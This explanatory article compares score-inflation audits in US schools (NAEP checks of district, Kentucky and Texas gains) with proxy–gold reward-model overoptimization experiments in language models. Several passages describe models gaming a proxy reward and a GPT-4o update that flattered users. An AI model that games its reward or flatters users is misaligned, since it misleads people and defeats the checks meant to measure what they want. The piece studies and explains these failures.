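# Score inflation audits in schools and proxy–gold experiments on reward models

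## Background: tests and reward models as stand-ins for a goal

A school test score stands in for what students know of a subject, which nobody can measure in full. Similarly, a reward model, a component used in training chatbots such as ChatGPT, gives answers a score that stands in for what people want from them. Either score is useful as long as it rises and falls with what it represents. When somebody works hard to raise the score itself, it can rise without a matching improvement in what students know or in how well answers meet people's wants.

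Education researchers have looked for score inflation in American schools since around 1990. Their main method compares gains on a test that carries rewards or penalties with gains on a second test of the same subject that carries few or none. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) at OpenAI ran a comparable check on language models. They optimised the models against one reward model and scored the results with another. Comparing the two methods raises the questions of what kinds of failure each can detect, what the later one made measurable that the school studies could not measure, and whether the machine-learning researchers knew of and used the earlier work.

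### A test score is a sample

The *domain* of a test is all the knowledge and skill that its score is meant to reflect, such as eighth-grade mathematics or a student's vocabulary. No test covers it all. In *Measuring Up*, the education researcher Daniel Koretz (2008) gives the example of a magazine editor who wants to hire interns with strong vocabularies and tests applicants on 40 words. Education Week (2008), using the same example, says a typical high school student knows about 11,000 root words, so the test covers fewer than four in every thousand.

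The editor has to choose words that some applicants know and others do not, such as "feckless" and "disparage". Very rare words are useless because every applicant scores close to zero, and so are everyday words, because everyone gets them right. "Feckless" is on the test because applicants who know it tend to know many other words too, not because the editor particularly cares whether an intern knows it. The score is useful only because of this link between the tested words and the untested ones.

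Sampling always introduces some error. If a second editor replaces "feckless" with the equally hard "parsimonious", some applicants gain a point and others lose one, but the average over a large group stays the same. Koretz calls this inconsistency measurement error and distinguishes it from validity, which is how well a score supports a particular conclusion. He treats validity as a property of the conclusion, not of the test itself. For example, a good statistics exam can support a conclusion about a student's knowledge of statistics but provide very little evidence about the student's knowledge of mathematics.

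### Stakes, score inflation and audit tests

A *high-stakes test* is one whose results bring rewards or penalties. In its *Assessment Glossary*, the National Council on Measurement in Education (NCME) describes these as "important, direct consequences for individuals, programs, or institutions". Texas in the 1990s is a standard example. Students there had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and the scores affected how teachers and principals were evaluated and, in some cases, what they were paid, according to *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000).

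Stakes matter because a test samples only part of a domain. Koretz imagines getting hold of the editor's 40 words and teaching them to each applicant on the way to the test. Most applicants now score high whatever their vocabulary, and the attentive ones outscore the well-read ones. Scores on the 40 words no longer indicate how many of the other 11,000 an applicant knows, even though nothing was wrong with the words or the test. Koretz calls the result *score inflation*, an increase in scores without a matching increase in proficiency in the domain. In Education Week (2008), he compared a test to a political poll. A small sample does little harm when stakes are low, but high stakes give teachers a strong incentive to concentrate on the sampled content and neglect the rest. Pollsters do not face this problem in the same form, because candidates do not campaign only to the thousand people who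 will answer the survey.

Scores can be inflated without cheating, and some test preparation produces real gains. Koretz sorts test preparation into seven kinds. Working more effectively, teaching more and working harder produce real gains unless schools carry them to excess. Cheating never produces real gains. Reallocation, alignment and coaching can each produce real gains, inflation or a mixture. *Reallocation* means moving class time and effort towards the content of a specific test, which inflates scores when the neglected material is also an important part of the domain. Koretz regards *alignment*, which means matching teaching to official standards, as simply reallocation, and he rejects the common view that it protects against inflation. *Coaching* means teaching small details of the test itself, such as how to eliminate wrong answers in a multiple-choice question about equations.

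After reallocation, students do know the tested material, and their scores are misleading only about the rest of the domain. Coaching can make scores overstate what students know even of the tested material, because the trick with the answer options doesn't work on questions without them.

Koretz considers test preparation good if the gains carry over to other measures of the domain and to performance outside school. Researchers examine gains on a high-stakes test with an *audit test*, a second test of the same subject that is under little pressure. Students who have learned more mathematics should do better on both tests, but if teachers have mostly drilled the high-stakes test's content and format, the audit test should show less of the gain. This reasoning holds only if the two tests cover much the same domain and schools don't prepare for the audit test.

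### The National Assessment of Educational Progress

In the United States, the usual audit test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a federal survey of achievement that began around 1970. The National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) administers it, and an independent, bipartisan Governing Board sets its policy and content frameworks.

NAEP does not give individual students scores. NCES's *Select Participants* explains that schools are drawn with probability proportional to their size, and students are then picked at random within each school. It also says that NCES reports results only for the nation, the states and some large urban districts. NCES's *National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP)* (2017) gives the average state sample as 2,500 students in about 100 public schools for each grade and subject.

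The questions are also a sample. Covering a subject's framework takes several hundred questions, far too many for one sitting, so NAEP uses *matrix sampling*. Each student answers a different portion of the pool, usually for 50 to 60 minutes, and the portions overlap so that statisticians can combine them into an estimate for the group. NAEP can do this because it doesn't report individual scores. A state that wants a fair score for every child has to give all children much the same questions, so its test can cover only a small part of the domain.

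The U.S. Code keeps the pressure to raise NAEP scores low by forbidding federal agents to use the data to reward or punish students, teachers, schools or school districts. It also makes participation voluntary for students and schools, and keeps information about individual schools confidential. Most pupils will never take the test and it yields no result for the school, so a principal has nothing to gain from drilling pupils for it. NAEP's own field staff have run the sessions since 2002. Before then, including in the years of the best-known audits, NCES relied heavily on school personnel.

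Students may not try hard on NAEP because it does not count. Klein and colleagues accept this but argue that any loss of effort should stay fairly constant over the years and so should not distort a comparison of gains. NAEP also covers only a few grades and skips years, and because it provides no school or student scores, it cannot show which schools inflated their results.

The content of main NAEP also changes over time. The long-term trend assessment, a separate version that samples students by age, has kept its questions largely unchanged, and the National Assessment Governing Board warns against comparing the two directly. Soldner and Muldoon (2026) explain in *What's on the Horizon for the 2026 Nation's Report Card* that the 2026 round was the first to use new frameworks in mathematics and reading, and that most schools could run it on their own devices. NCES planned a separate study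 to confirm that changes in scores reflect what students know rather than the device or the framework. The mathematics and reading results are due in early 2027.

### A reward model is a sample of human judgement

People find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to write down what makes an answer good. So developers of language models give the model a prompt, collect two answers and ask a person which is better. After many such comparisons, they train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict people's choices.

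The reward model is usually itself a language model, altered so that it outputs a single number for a prompt and an answer. Training adjusts it until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. In the standard form the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between the two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

where r is the reward. If A scores one point more than B, the model predicts that people will choose A about 73 times in 100. Adding ten points to every score would change nothing, so the zero point of a reward scale is arbitrary.

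The comparisons are a sample, like the 40 words in the vocabulary test. Even a hundred thousand of them cover a tiny share of the prompts that users might type and the answers that a model might give. Developers care about whether the reward model ranks new answers as people would, not about those particular pairs. A reward model is also one step further from the goal than a vocabulary test is. The goal is what people want, their recorded choices are a partial sample of it, and the reward model is an imperfect fit to that sample. As a result, a reward model can misjudge the answer it is scoring, whereas the 40 words in a vocabulary test are marked correctly.

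### How developers optimise against a reward model

The score that developers optimise is the *proxy reward*. They have two common ways of raising it.

With *reinforcement learning*, they change the language model. The language model writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less probable. This repeats over many thousands of prompts, each time starting from the updated model.

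*Best-of-n* leaves the language model unchanged. The language model writes n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores each one, and the developer keeps the answer with the highest score. A larger n means a more extensive search for answers that the reward model scores highly.

The usual measure of how far either procedure has moved the outputs from those of the starting model is the *KL divergence* (Kullback–Leibler divergence). Each answer from the optimised model has one probability under that model and another under the starting model. The KL divergence is the average, over many such answers, of the natural logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, and is measured in nats. It is zero when the two models behave identically. At one nat, a typical answer is about 2.7 times as probable under the optimised model as under the starting model.

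For best-of-n, researchers can calculate the divergence from n alone:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

Choosing the best of 4 answers gives a KL divergence of about 0.6 nats, the best of 1,000 about 5.9, and the best of 60,000 about 10, so each further nat requires many more answers. These figures come from a formula that doesn't apply to reinforcement learning, where researchers have to estimate the divergence from the model's outputs. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produces a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n for a similar effect on the reward, and they advise against using KL to compare the amount of optimisation across the two methods. KL does work well for comparing amounts of optimisation within one method.

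This kind of optimisation can go wrong in a released product. In *Lecture 9* of his course on reinforcement learning from human feedback, Lambert describes OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, after which the chatbot praised almost anything users told it. Part of the reward came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI said this signal overpowered the others. The new version did well on standard benchmarks, and trial users preferred it. Some expert testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI had no deployment evaluation that tracked flattery. It withdrew the update within days.

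In an experiment, researchers can supply the missing check by choosing a second score, the *gold reward*, which they treat as the truth and never optimise directly. The gold reward plays the role that NAEP plays for a state test. Both are *reference measures*, a general name for whatever one checks the optimised score against. Human ratings and later outcomes can also be reference measures.

### Putting two scores on one scale

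Researchers cannot directly compare a 20-point gain on one test with a 3-point gain on another, so they divide each gain by the standard deviation of the scores, which measures how widely they spread around the average. The result is a gain in *standard deviation (SD) units*, or an effect size.

Suppose that the average score on a state test rises from 500 to 520, with a standard deviation (SD) of 50. The gain is 20/50 = 0.40 SD. On the audit test, the average rises from 240 to 243 with an SD of 30, a gain of 3/30 = 0.10 SD. The gain on the state test is 0.30 SD larger. By comparison, Klein and colleagues cite an effect of about 0.25 SD on third-grade reading from small classes in Tennessee.

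States prefer to publish the percentage of students who pass, which is easier to grasp but can mislead. Passing may be harder on one test than on another, and the percentage does not reflect changes among students far above or below the pass mark. If many students score just below the mark, a small improvement moves a large share of them above it.

Scores from proxy and gold reward models also have to be put on a common scale before one can be subtracted from the other. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model's scale so that the starting language model's average score was zero, set the variance of the gold scores to one, and rescaled the proxy scores to fit the gold model's preferences.

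### A gap and a decline are different findings

There is a *gap* when the optimised score rises more than the reference measure. In the example above, they rose by 0.40 SD and 0.10 SD respectively. The students still learned something, and if the audit test fairly reflects the domain, about a quarter of the reported gain was real. If the audit average had instead dropped from 240 to 237, the gap would have widened to 0.50 SD. There would also have been a *decline*, a worse finding, in which performance on the reference measure is lower than it was before anyone started working on the score.

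A gap between the two scores and a decline in the reference score need different evidence. To establish a gap, researchers have to put both scores on a common scale and show that both should have reflected the same improvement. To establish a decline, they need only the reference score, with no conversion of units. The cause of a decline is harder to identify in schools than in experiments on language models. This year's fourth-graders are different children from those of four years ago, and their scores may fall for reasons unrelated to the test. An experiment on a language model starts from a fixed model, which researchers can score again at any time.

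The machine-learning literature sometimes conflates a gap between proxy and gold reward with a decline in gold reward. Gao and colleagues introduce *overoptimization* as optimising a proxy so much that the true objective suffers, but later in the same paper they also use the size of the proxy–gold gap to measure how much overoptimization has occurred. It is safer to reserve the term for the stage at which further optimisation of the proxy lowers the gold reward, because a gap can open long before that stage, or without that stage ever being reached.

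Neither finding is the same as overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones of the same kind. Lambert explains that an over-optimised model does get better at earning the proxy reward, on new prompts as well as old ones, and that the fault lies in what the proxy measures. Texas schools offer a close parallel. The state released its test questions every year and wrote new ones, but Klein and colleagues note that the format and content changed very little. Students who had practised on old papers could do well on each new one, so a different test was needed to expose the inflation.

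Texas fourth-graders' reading scores rose in the 1990s on both the state's own test and a different test, NAEP, but by much less on NAEP. For the language models of 2022, the gold reward also rose at first, but then fell while the proxy reward kept rising.

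## Audits that compare gains on two tests

In 1987, a physician named John Cannell reported that all 50 states were scoring above the national average in elementary school. His report brought doubts about rising American test scores to the public. Critics named the result the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average.

The result is possible because the "national average" came from an earlier group of students. A test publisher gives a new test to a national sample once, then compares students with that sample for years afterwards. The sample's results are the test's *norms*. Most states will beat the old average if students across the country learn more after the norming year, but also if teachers get used to the test and teach to it. Cannell's figures could not separate these explanations.

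Linn, Graue and Sanders (1990) checked whether score gains also appeared on NAEP. Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, summarise the evidence that the gains of the late 1980s were partly spurious and that independent NAEP results did not support them. The inflation was larger in mathematics than in reading.

### The procedure

Researchers who audit a score gain in this way go through four steps:

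1. They choose a second test of the same domain that teachers have little reason to prepare for.
2. They find the average score on both tests in an earlier and a later year, for the same grade and, as far as possible, the same population of students.
3. They put both gains in SD units and subtract one from the other.
4. They ask what else, apart from inflation, could have made the two gains differ.

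The third step in symbols is

gap = (H₂ − H₁)/SD_H − (A₂ − A₁)/SD_A

where H is the average on the high-stakes test, A is the average on the audit test, and 1 and 2 stand for the earlier and later years.

The arithmetic is easy, and most disputes are about the fourth step. Student effort is one example. Low effort on the audit test cancels out in the subtraction if it stays constant and researchers have audit results for both years. But the subtraction does not correct for a change in effort, such as when students start trying harder on the high-stakes test because their school has persuaded them that it matters. Their scores then rise even though they have neither learned more nor been drilled.

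Changes in who takes the tests can also create a gap between the gains. If a school leaves more of its weakest students out of one test than it used to, the average on that test goes up. Differences in content can create a gap too. If the state test is mostly arithmetic and the audit test is half geometry, better teaching of arithmetic will raise the state score more. Whether to call that difference inflation depends on what the public takes "mathematics" to mean.

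Few audits have had ideal data for all four steps. The three best-known audits each had to use whatever data a district or state had available, and their weak points differ.

### An abandoned test in one school district

Koretz, Linn and their co-authors studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district whose name they promised to keep secret. In three-quarters of the schools they sampled, non-Asian minorities made up at least 70 per cent of enrolment. The district bought ordinary multiple-choice tests from commercial publishers and published each school's median score. It used one test, which the researchers call Test C, until spring 1986, and another, Test B, from 1987. People in the district regarded the testing as high-stakes.

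The switch made an audit possible because, by 1990, teachers had gone four years without a reason to prepare students for Test C. The researchers randomly selected whole classrooms within schools and randomly divided the schools into groups that took different tests. One group of 840 students in 36 schools took Test C again.

The table gives the median school's score in *grade equivalents*. A score of 3.7 is what a typical American student achieves in the seventh month of third grade, with ten months to a school year. The district tested in spring, so 3.7 was the national average.

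| Subject | Test C, 1986 | Test B, 1987 | Test B, 1990 | Test C again, 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4.25 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 3.83 |
| Reading | 3.8 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| Vocabulary | 3.8 | not reported | 3.6 | 3.4 |

The median school's published mathematics score fell by about half a school year when the new test arrived and had fully recovered by 1990. On Test C, however, the schools scored about four months below their own 1986 level.

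The drop in 1987 is weak evidence by itself, because Test B's norms were seven years newer than Test C's and harder. Comparing the 1986 and 1990 results on Test C avoids this problem, since the questions and norms were identical. Third-graders in 1990 may still have known less mathematics than those in 1986, or preparation for Test C may have inflated the 1986 scores and then lapsed. In either case, the 1990 result on Test B was a poor predictor of how students would do on a similar test they had not prepared for.

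To compare the two tests within 1990, Koretz and colleagues converted the Test C results to newer norms, which lowered the mathematics median to 3.7, six months below the Test B median. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower on Test C, and only five scored higher, by about three months at most. The largest gap was three years and three months, at the school with the highest Test B median, which was 8.4 in third grade, compared with 5.1 on Test C. The researchers note that the scale of Test B stretches at the top, so part of this gap may be an artefact.

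The school comparisons needed a correction because the students who took Test C scored somewhat higher on Test B than their schoolmates did. A comparison of roughly 750 students who took both tests needed no such correction and gave much the same result in mathematics. The median student was at the 67th percentile nationally on Test B and the 51st on Test C, a difference of about 0.4 SD if national scores are roughly normally distributed.

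The reading results are less clear. The median school gained only one month on Test B between 1987 and 1990, so there was little gain to audit. Scores on the two tests were also close in 1990. Students who took both had a median of 3.4 on each, at the 42nd percentile on Test B and the 38th on Test C. Yet reading scores on Test C had fallen by four months since 1986, as in mathematics. In vocabulary, the same students were at the 48th percentile on Test B and the 35th on Test C.

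### The parallel form and the different test

Students knew, or could guess, that the researchers' tests had no consequences. Koretz and colleagues had only one year of results for most of their comparisons, so low effort could have produced the whole difference. To check, they gave about 135 students a *parallel form* of Test B a few weeks after the official one, with the same kind of content and the same format but different questions.

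Scores barely changed. The median in mathematics was at the 78th percentile on both forms, while reading fell from the 57th to the 55th and vocabulary rose from the 61st to the 63rd. If students had been trying less hard on the researchers' tests, they should have done clearly worse. The researchers acknowledge that the students had just had practice on Test B, which could have hidden a loss of effort. But to explain the mathematics results, the practice would have had to almost exactly cancel a loss worth several months of schooling.

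The parallel form also rules out the simplest kind of cheating, in which teachers drill students on the actual questions. But it cannot reveal inflation from practice on the test's usual topics and layout, and neither could the new papers Texas used each year.

The researchers wrote a different test that covered the content of Test B and the district's curriculum but used open-ended questions and multiple-choice questions with more than one right answer. These formats are harder for all students, so a lower raw score would not be enough to show that Test B scores were inflated. The researchers therefore gave the new test in two other districts, one with low-stakes testing and one with high-stakes testing that did not use Test B, to work out which scores on the two tests corresponded. In the original district, 620 students took the new test in one subject and 707 in the other. Their scores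 were 15 percentile points and seven months lower than on Test B in mathematics, and seven points and three months lower in reading.

This result is hard to attribute to unfamiliar topics, because the tests were meant to cover the same content. It suggests that part of what students had learned was tied to how questions were presented on Test B.

Koretz and colleagues also checked whether the student population had changed. Scores on Test C tended to fall more in schools whose minority enrolment had grown, with correlations between −0.24 and −0.31. But average minority enrolment had hardly changed, so this could not explain the overall fall. They had also expected more inflation in schools with many poor and minority students, but found almost no relationship.

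The study shows that in one grade in one district, a mathematics score overstated how well students would do on other mathematics tests by about half a school year or more. Koretz and colleagues inferred from the scores that teachers were concentrating on material specific to Test B. They consider this inference clear, and they left the direct evidence on teaching to a companion paper by Shepard. They also called their results preliminary.

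Phelps, in *Source of Lake Wobegon*, objects that the case for score inflation rests on little evidence, and he points out that the district and its tests are both anonymous. Outsiders cannot repeat the work for this reason, but the researchers needed secrecy to get access. Many districts refused to take part, and one main site withdrew weeks before the testing because it feared the political damage of being identified. Studies of whole states avoid this problem because state scores and NAEP results are public.

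### Kentucky: reading scores that NAEP did not confirm

Kentucky rebuilt its school system after a judge, Ray Corns, found the state's entire legal framework for education unconstitutional, as Cunningham recounts in *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System*. The 1990 reform centred on a new test, the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS), which was meant to follow the state's standards closely. Students' writing portfolios also counted towards the results. KIRIS had little in common with the off-the-shelf tests used in the anonymous district.

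The pressure was also more explicit. Teachers could earn bonuses for higher scores. In 1994, Education Week reported that the heaviest penalty would apply to schools that fell five points or more below their 1992 baseline. Outside educators would manage the staff at those schools, and students could leave for other schools. The state had by then postponed this penalty until 1996.

Scores on Kentucky's KIRIS tests rose quickly. White (1997), in *Ky. Test Scores Up as KIRIS Criticism Lingers*, reported gains in every subject at the elementary, middle and high school levels, with the largest in reading and mathematics. In their RAND Corporation study, *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System*, Koretz and Barron (1998) examined how far such gains reflected learning.

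The contrast was sharpest in fourth-grade reading, where scores rose steeply on KIRIS between 1992 and 1994 but slipped slightly on NAEP, as Koretz later told Education Week. He argued that the two should have moved more or less together and called the state gains "bogus". Kentucky's official NAEP average was 213 in 1992, according to NCES, and 211.6 in 1994, according to Lauress Wise's analysis of the state's later results. That difference is well within the usual sampling error for a state, so there is no good evidence that reading declined, although the trends on the two tests did differ.

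Differences in timing or in the students are unlikely to explain that gap, because both tests covered the same grade and the same two years, and two years is a short time for the make-up of a state's fourth grade to change much. Low effort on NAEP is also an unlikely explanation, since effort would have had to fall between 1992 and 1994 by just enough to hide a large improvement. Differences in content remain a possible cause. A state may reasonably emphasise some reading skills over others, but a parent who hears that reading has improved sharply will expect at least some of the improvement to appear on another reading test.

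For older students, the outside measure was the ACT, a college-entrance exam. Education Week (1998) reported that researchers had asked why the yearly gains on the state test did not appear on the ACT. Unlike with NAEP, students have every reason to do well on the ACT, so lack of effort is not a plausible explanation for flat scores. But also unlike NAEP, the ACT drew mostly students considering college, and its average can fall if more students with weaker preparation apply. Kentucky also had not designed its test to match the ACT's content.

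Effort may have mattered more on KIRIS. Education Week reported substantial gains among 12th-graders in mathematics, reading, science and social studies by 1994. Students in their last year of school have little reason to care about a test that rewards or punishes only the school. If teachers persuaded them to take it seriously, scores would have risen with no change in what they knew. The gain would then overstate how much students had learned, which is what matters to the public, but the error would be that the earlier scores were too low.

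Koretz, Barron and colleagues (1996) also surveyed Kentucky teachers about the causes of the gains, in *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)*. The teachers said that they had made broad changes to their teaching and had also prepared students specifically for the test. They gave test preparation and familiarity much more credit for the early gains than improved knowledge or skills. These are opinions, and teachers who disliked the reform may have wanted to play down its results. But teachers also had an obvious reason to credit better learning, since the gains reflected well on them. Koretz and Barron also looked for signs of preparation in the test itself by comparing reused questions with new ones.

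Kentucky's NAEP reading scores did rise later, to an average of 217.5 in 1998, a statistically significant gain of 5.9 points since 1994. Education Week reported that Kentucky was one of only three states to score significantly higher than in both earlier rounds, and that it had moved from about two points below the national average to four above. State leaders saw this as proof that the reform was working.

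The share of the NAEP sample that schools excluded because of a disability or limited English rose from 3.9 per cent in 1994 to 8.9 per cent in 1998. If the additional five per cent would have scored 40 points below everyone else, leaving them out would raise the average by about two points, a third of the reported gain. Wise estimated the effect of the exclusions using the excluded students' results on KIRIS, which the state gave to all fourth-graders.

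Kentucky's students may have been reading better by 1998, but that would not validate the large gains the state had announced four years earlier for 1992–94, when NAEP showed no improvement. Writing the test to official standards had not prevented score inflation. In Education Week, Koretz counted Kentucky among the most serious cases of inflation in the research literature.

### Texas: gains several times larger on the state test

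Texas attracted attention for the size of its score gains and for the claim that its schools were closing the score gap between white students and Black and Hispanic students. Klein and his co-authors at RAND examined both by comparing results on the state test, the Texas Assessment of Academic Skills, with results on NAEP.

Their cleanest comparison is in fourth-grade reading, because both tests have results for 1994 and 1998. White students gained 0.31 SD on the state test and 0.13 SD on NAEP, so their NAEP gain was about two-fifths of their state-test gain. Other groups gained more on the state test, up to 0.49 SD, but students of colour gained 0.15 SD on NAEP. For the group with the largest state-test gain, the NAEP gain was less than a third as large.

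NAEP gains in one state can reflect a national trend, so Klein and colleagues also compared Texas with the rest of the country. Fourth-grade reading improved about as much nationally as it did in Texas. Only white students in Texas did better than their counterparts elsewhere, by 0.08 SD. If the state's testing programme raised reading achievement, it did so by no more than other states did in those years.

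In mathematics, the NAEP results cover 1992 to 1996 and the state results cover 1994 to 1998, so only two years overlap. The periods differ because the state test was not fully in place until 1994 and NAEP ran on its own schedule. Fourth-graders gained between 0.25 SD and 0.43 SD on NAEP, well above the national improvement, but their gains on the state test were much larger, especially for students of colour. In eighth grade, the NAEP gains were only slightly above the national ones, while the state gains were again very large.

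The mismatch weakens the comparison, since Texas might have improved faster after 1996 than before, but it does not affect the evidence that fourth-grade mathematics improved. A gain of 0.25 SD or more on a test that nobody drilled for is substantial and is the best result for Texas in the study.

Klein and colleagues also compared the NAEP scores of fourth-graders with those of eighth-graders four years later. The two samples come from roughly the same generation of students, though not the same individuals. In mathematics, White eighth-graders in Texas in 1996 scored 56 points higher than White fourth-graders there had in 1992, compared with a gain of 54 points nationally. The gain for Black students was 50 points both in Texas and nationally, and the gain for Hispanic students was 47 points in Texas and 49 nationally. In reading, every group's gain was one point smaller in Texas than nationally.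 The state test has no common scale across grades, so Klein and colleagues could not calculate the same gains on it.

Other evidence seemed to favour Texas. A separate RAND study by Grissmer and colleagues, from the same year, found that Texas scored higher on NAEP than other states after allowing for students' backgrounds. Grissmer and colleagues compared how high scores were, whereas Klein and colleagues measured how much they had changed, so both findings can be true. The state education agency had also given a sample of students a national commercial test, on which they did slightly better than average. But schools chose which classes took it, and the agency did not publish those students' state test scores. Without those scores, nobody could tell whether the sample was typical, so the results could not be used to audit the state test.

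### Opposite pictures of the gap between groups

The results of the two tests differed most in the gaps between groups. In 1998 white fourth-graders in Texas scored one standard deviation higher than Black fourth-graders in NAEP reading, a slightly larger gap than in 1994. The gap on the state test started smaller and shrank to about half the size of the NAEP gap. The pattern was the same for Hispanic students and in mathematics.

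The gap between white students and students of colour widened only slightly on NAEP, and it is safer to conclude that it hardly changed. In reading, the two groups gained about the same amount. But the large narrowing that officials were celebrating did not appear on NAEP.

One explanation is that schools with many poor and minority students spent more time drilling for the state test. These schools were under the most pressure, and Klein and colleagues cite a survey in which teachers in low-performing schools reported more test preparation. The anonymous district had shown no such pattern, so the explanation does not hold everywhere.

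If the state test was too easy, the difference between groups could also have shrunk without any drilling, because the best students would reach the top of the scale while weaker students continued to catch up. In a separate sample of fifth-graders, most of them poor, seven per cent answered at least 95 per cent of the reading questions correctly, and nine per cent did so in mathematics. But such a ceiling would also hold down the state's average gain, so it cannot explain why gains on the state test were several times larger than on NAEP.

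Klein and colleagues say that they do not know what caused the discrepancies. They consider narrow test preparation plausible and mention schools that hired outside contractors to work on scores. They assumed that the two tests covered much the same reading and mathematics, but did not compare the content in detail. Cheating is also possible, because teachers gave the state test to their own students. The study establishes the gap but not how much of it came from drilling, cheating or differences in test content.

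Changes in who took the tests probably do not explain the gap in gains. Texas was excluding more students with disabilities from NAEP, and more students were dropping out or repeating a grade. Klein and colleagues point out that these changes would make the NAEP gains look better than they were, so correcting for them would widen the gap.

### Twenty schools and three more tests

NAEP has no results for individual schools, but Klein and colleagues had some school-level evidence from another project. In that project, about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools took the state reading and mathematics tests in spring 1997. A few weeks later they took three more tests: a multiple-choice science test, an open-ended mathematics test, and a science test in which they carried out experiments and wrote up the results.

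The researchers calculated correlations between test scores, first for individual students and then for the averages of the 20 schools. A correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly high scores on one test go with high scores on another.

| Comparison | Students | Schools |
|---|---|---|
| The three added tests with each other | 0.53 to 0.57 | 0.71 to 0.88 |
| State tests with the added tests | 0.42 to 0.53 | −0.07 to 0.21 |
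| State mathematics with state reading | 0.81 | 0.85 |

Correlations between tests normally get stronger when researchers compare school averages instead of individual scores, because individual luck cancels out. This happened among the three added tests, but the correlation between the state tests and the others almost vanished. Students who did well on the state test tended to do well on the rest, but a school's average on the state test barely predicted its average on the others.

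The link between poverty and scores also differed between the tests. Schools with more students in the subsidised lunch programme had much lower averages on the added tests, with correlations from −0.66 to −0.76. On the state tests, the correlations were 0.13 for mathematics and −0.21 for reading. Schools with very many or very few poor students did better in state mathematics than those in between.

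If some schools drilled hard for the state test and others did not, one would expect school averages to depend partly on the drilling, while stronger students would still outscore weaker ones within each school. The data include no measure of drilling, though, and they cannot show gains because everyone took each test only once. Only one of the three added tests covered a subject on the state test, so the other two are not audit tests in the strict sense.

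The sample is also small. With 20 schools, an observed correlation near zero is compatible with a true one of about 0.4. The schools came from one part of Texas and were not selected to represent even that region. Klein and colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from them, and recommended that states occasionally give outside tests to check their own results.

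## What a gap between state tests and NAEP can prove

When scores rise faster on a state's own test than on NAEP, the state scores may be inflated, but differences in content and changes in effort or in who takes the tests can also produce a gap. A gap can also be purely statistical if the state moved its pass mark, NAEP drew an unusual sample, or researchers compared figures that mean different things on the two tests.

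### Percentages can create or hide a gap

Pass rates, which states often publish as the percentage of "proficient" students, can mislead when the pass mark is harder to reach on one test than on the other. The table gives two invented examples in which scores follow a bell curve.

| Example | Test | True gain | Pass mark | Passing before | Passing after | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State | 0.20 SD | at the average | 50.0% | 57.9% | 7.9 points |
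| 1 | NAEP | 0.20 SD | 1.5 SD above the average | 6.7% | 9.7% | 3.0 points |
| 2 | State | 0.40 SD | 1.5 SD below the average | 93.3% | 97.1% | 3.8 points |
| 2 | NAEP | 0.10 SD | at the average | 50.0% | 54.0% | 4.0 points |

In example 1, students improved equally on both tests, but the gain on the state test appears more than twice as large as the gain on NAEP. In example 2, the state gain is four times the NAEP gain, but the percentages don't show this at all.

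The percentage of students who pass a test can even fall while the average score rises. Thiessen, Magda and Ho (2008), in *Nonparametric Comparisons of High-Stakes and Low-Stakes Trends*, simulated two years of scores on one test, with a higher average and a narrower spread in the second year. The share of students passing rose from 63 to 84 per cent with a pass mark of 500, did not change with a mark of 700, and fell from 5 to 2 per cent with a mark of 800. Many state–NAEP comparisons published in the mid-2000s used such percentages, which Thiessen and colleagues give as one reason the reports contradicted each other.

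### Comparing ranks instead of points

Gains in SD units depend on the test's scale, though not on a pass mark. A test publisher could stretch the top of the scale and squeeze the bottom without changing any student's rank, and the average gain would grow or shrink, or in some cases become a loss.

Ho (2007), in *Discrepancies Between Score Trends from NAEP and State Tests*, avoided this problem by using only the order of the scores. Suppose that someone picks one student at random from each year. The method asks for the probability, P, that the student from the later year has the higher score. If nothing has changed, P is 50 per cent. Stretching the scale has no effect on P, because the higher of two scores is still the higher one afterwards. A formula then converts P into something close to an effect size:

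V = √2 × Φ⁻¹(P)

where Φ⁻¹ is the point on a standard bell curve that has a share P of the curve below it. V is the distance between two bell curves, each with an SD of 1, that would produce the same P. In the simulated example P is 61 per cent and V is about 0.40, wherever the pass mark lies.

Researchers seldom have every student's score, but they can estimate P from the percentages that states publish for several pass marks. In the simulation, 37 per cent of students scored below 500 in the first year and 16 per cent in the second. Each pass mark provides one such pair of percentages, which researchers plot as a point. They draw a curve through the points, and the area under it is P. Most states publish percentages for only three or four pass marks, so the shape of the curve between the points is partly guesswork.

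State gains still exceeded NAEP gains on this measure, by an average of 0.08 SD across 26 states between 2003 and 2005, according to the summary in *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026). *Two Watches* also cites a study by Jacob that found a gap of the same size over two-year periods in four states in the 1990s. Thiessen and colleagues extended the scale-free comparison to 2007, with 215 pairs of trends from 32 states. The average gain in 2003–05 was 0.118 SD on state tests and 0.034 SD on NAEP. In 2005–07 the gains were 0.102 SD and 0.062 SD, so the gap roughly halved. In one of the more extreme cases, eighth-grade reading in South Carolina, scores rose by 0.25 SD on the state test between 2003 and 2005 and fell by 0.03 SD on NAEP. The choice of pass mark or scale cannot explain these differences.

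States with large gaps in 2003–05 did not tend to have large gaps in 2005–07. In the 60 cases where Thiessen and colleagues had results for both periods, the correlation between the two gaps was −0.14. This does not show that no state had a lasting problem, because sampling error alone would push the correlation below zero. If a state's 2005 NAEP sample happened to include weaker students, its NAEP gain would look too small in the first period and too large in the second. A single two-year gap is therefore a poor guide to which states have inflated scores.

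### Changed pass marks and missing students

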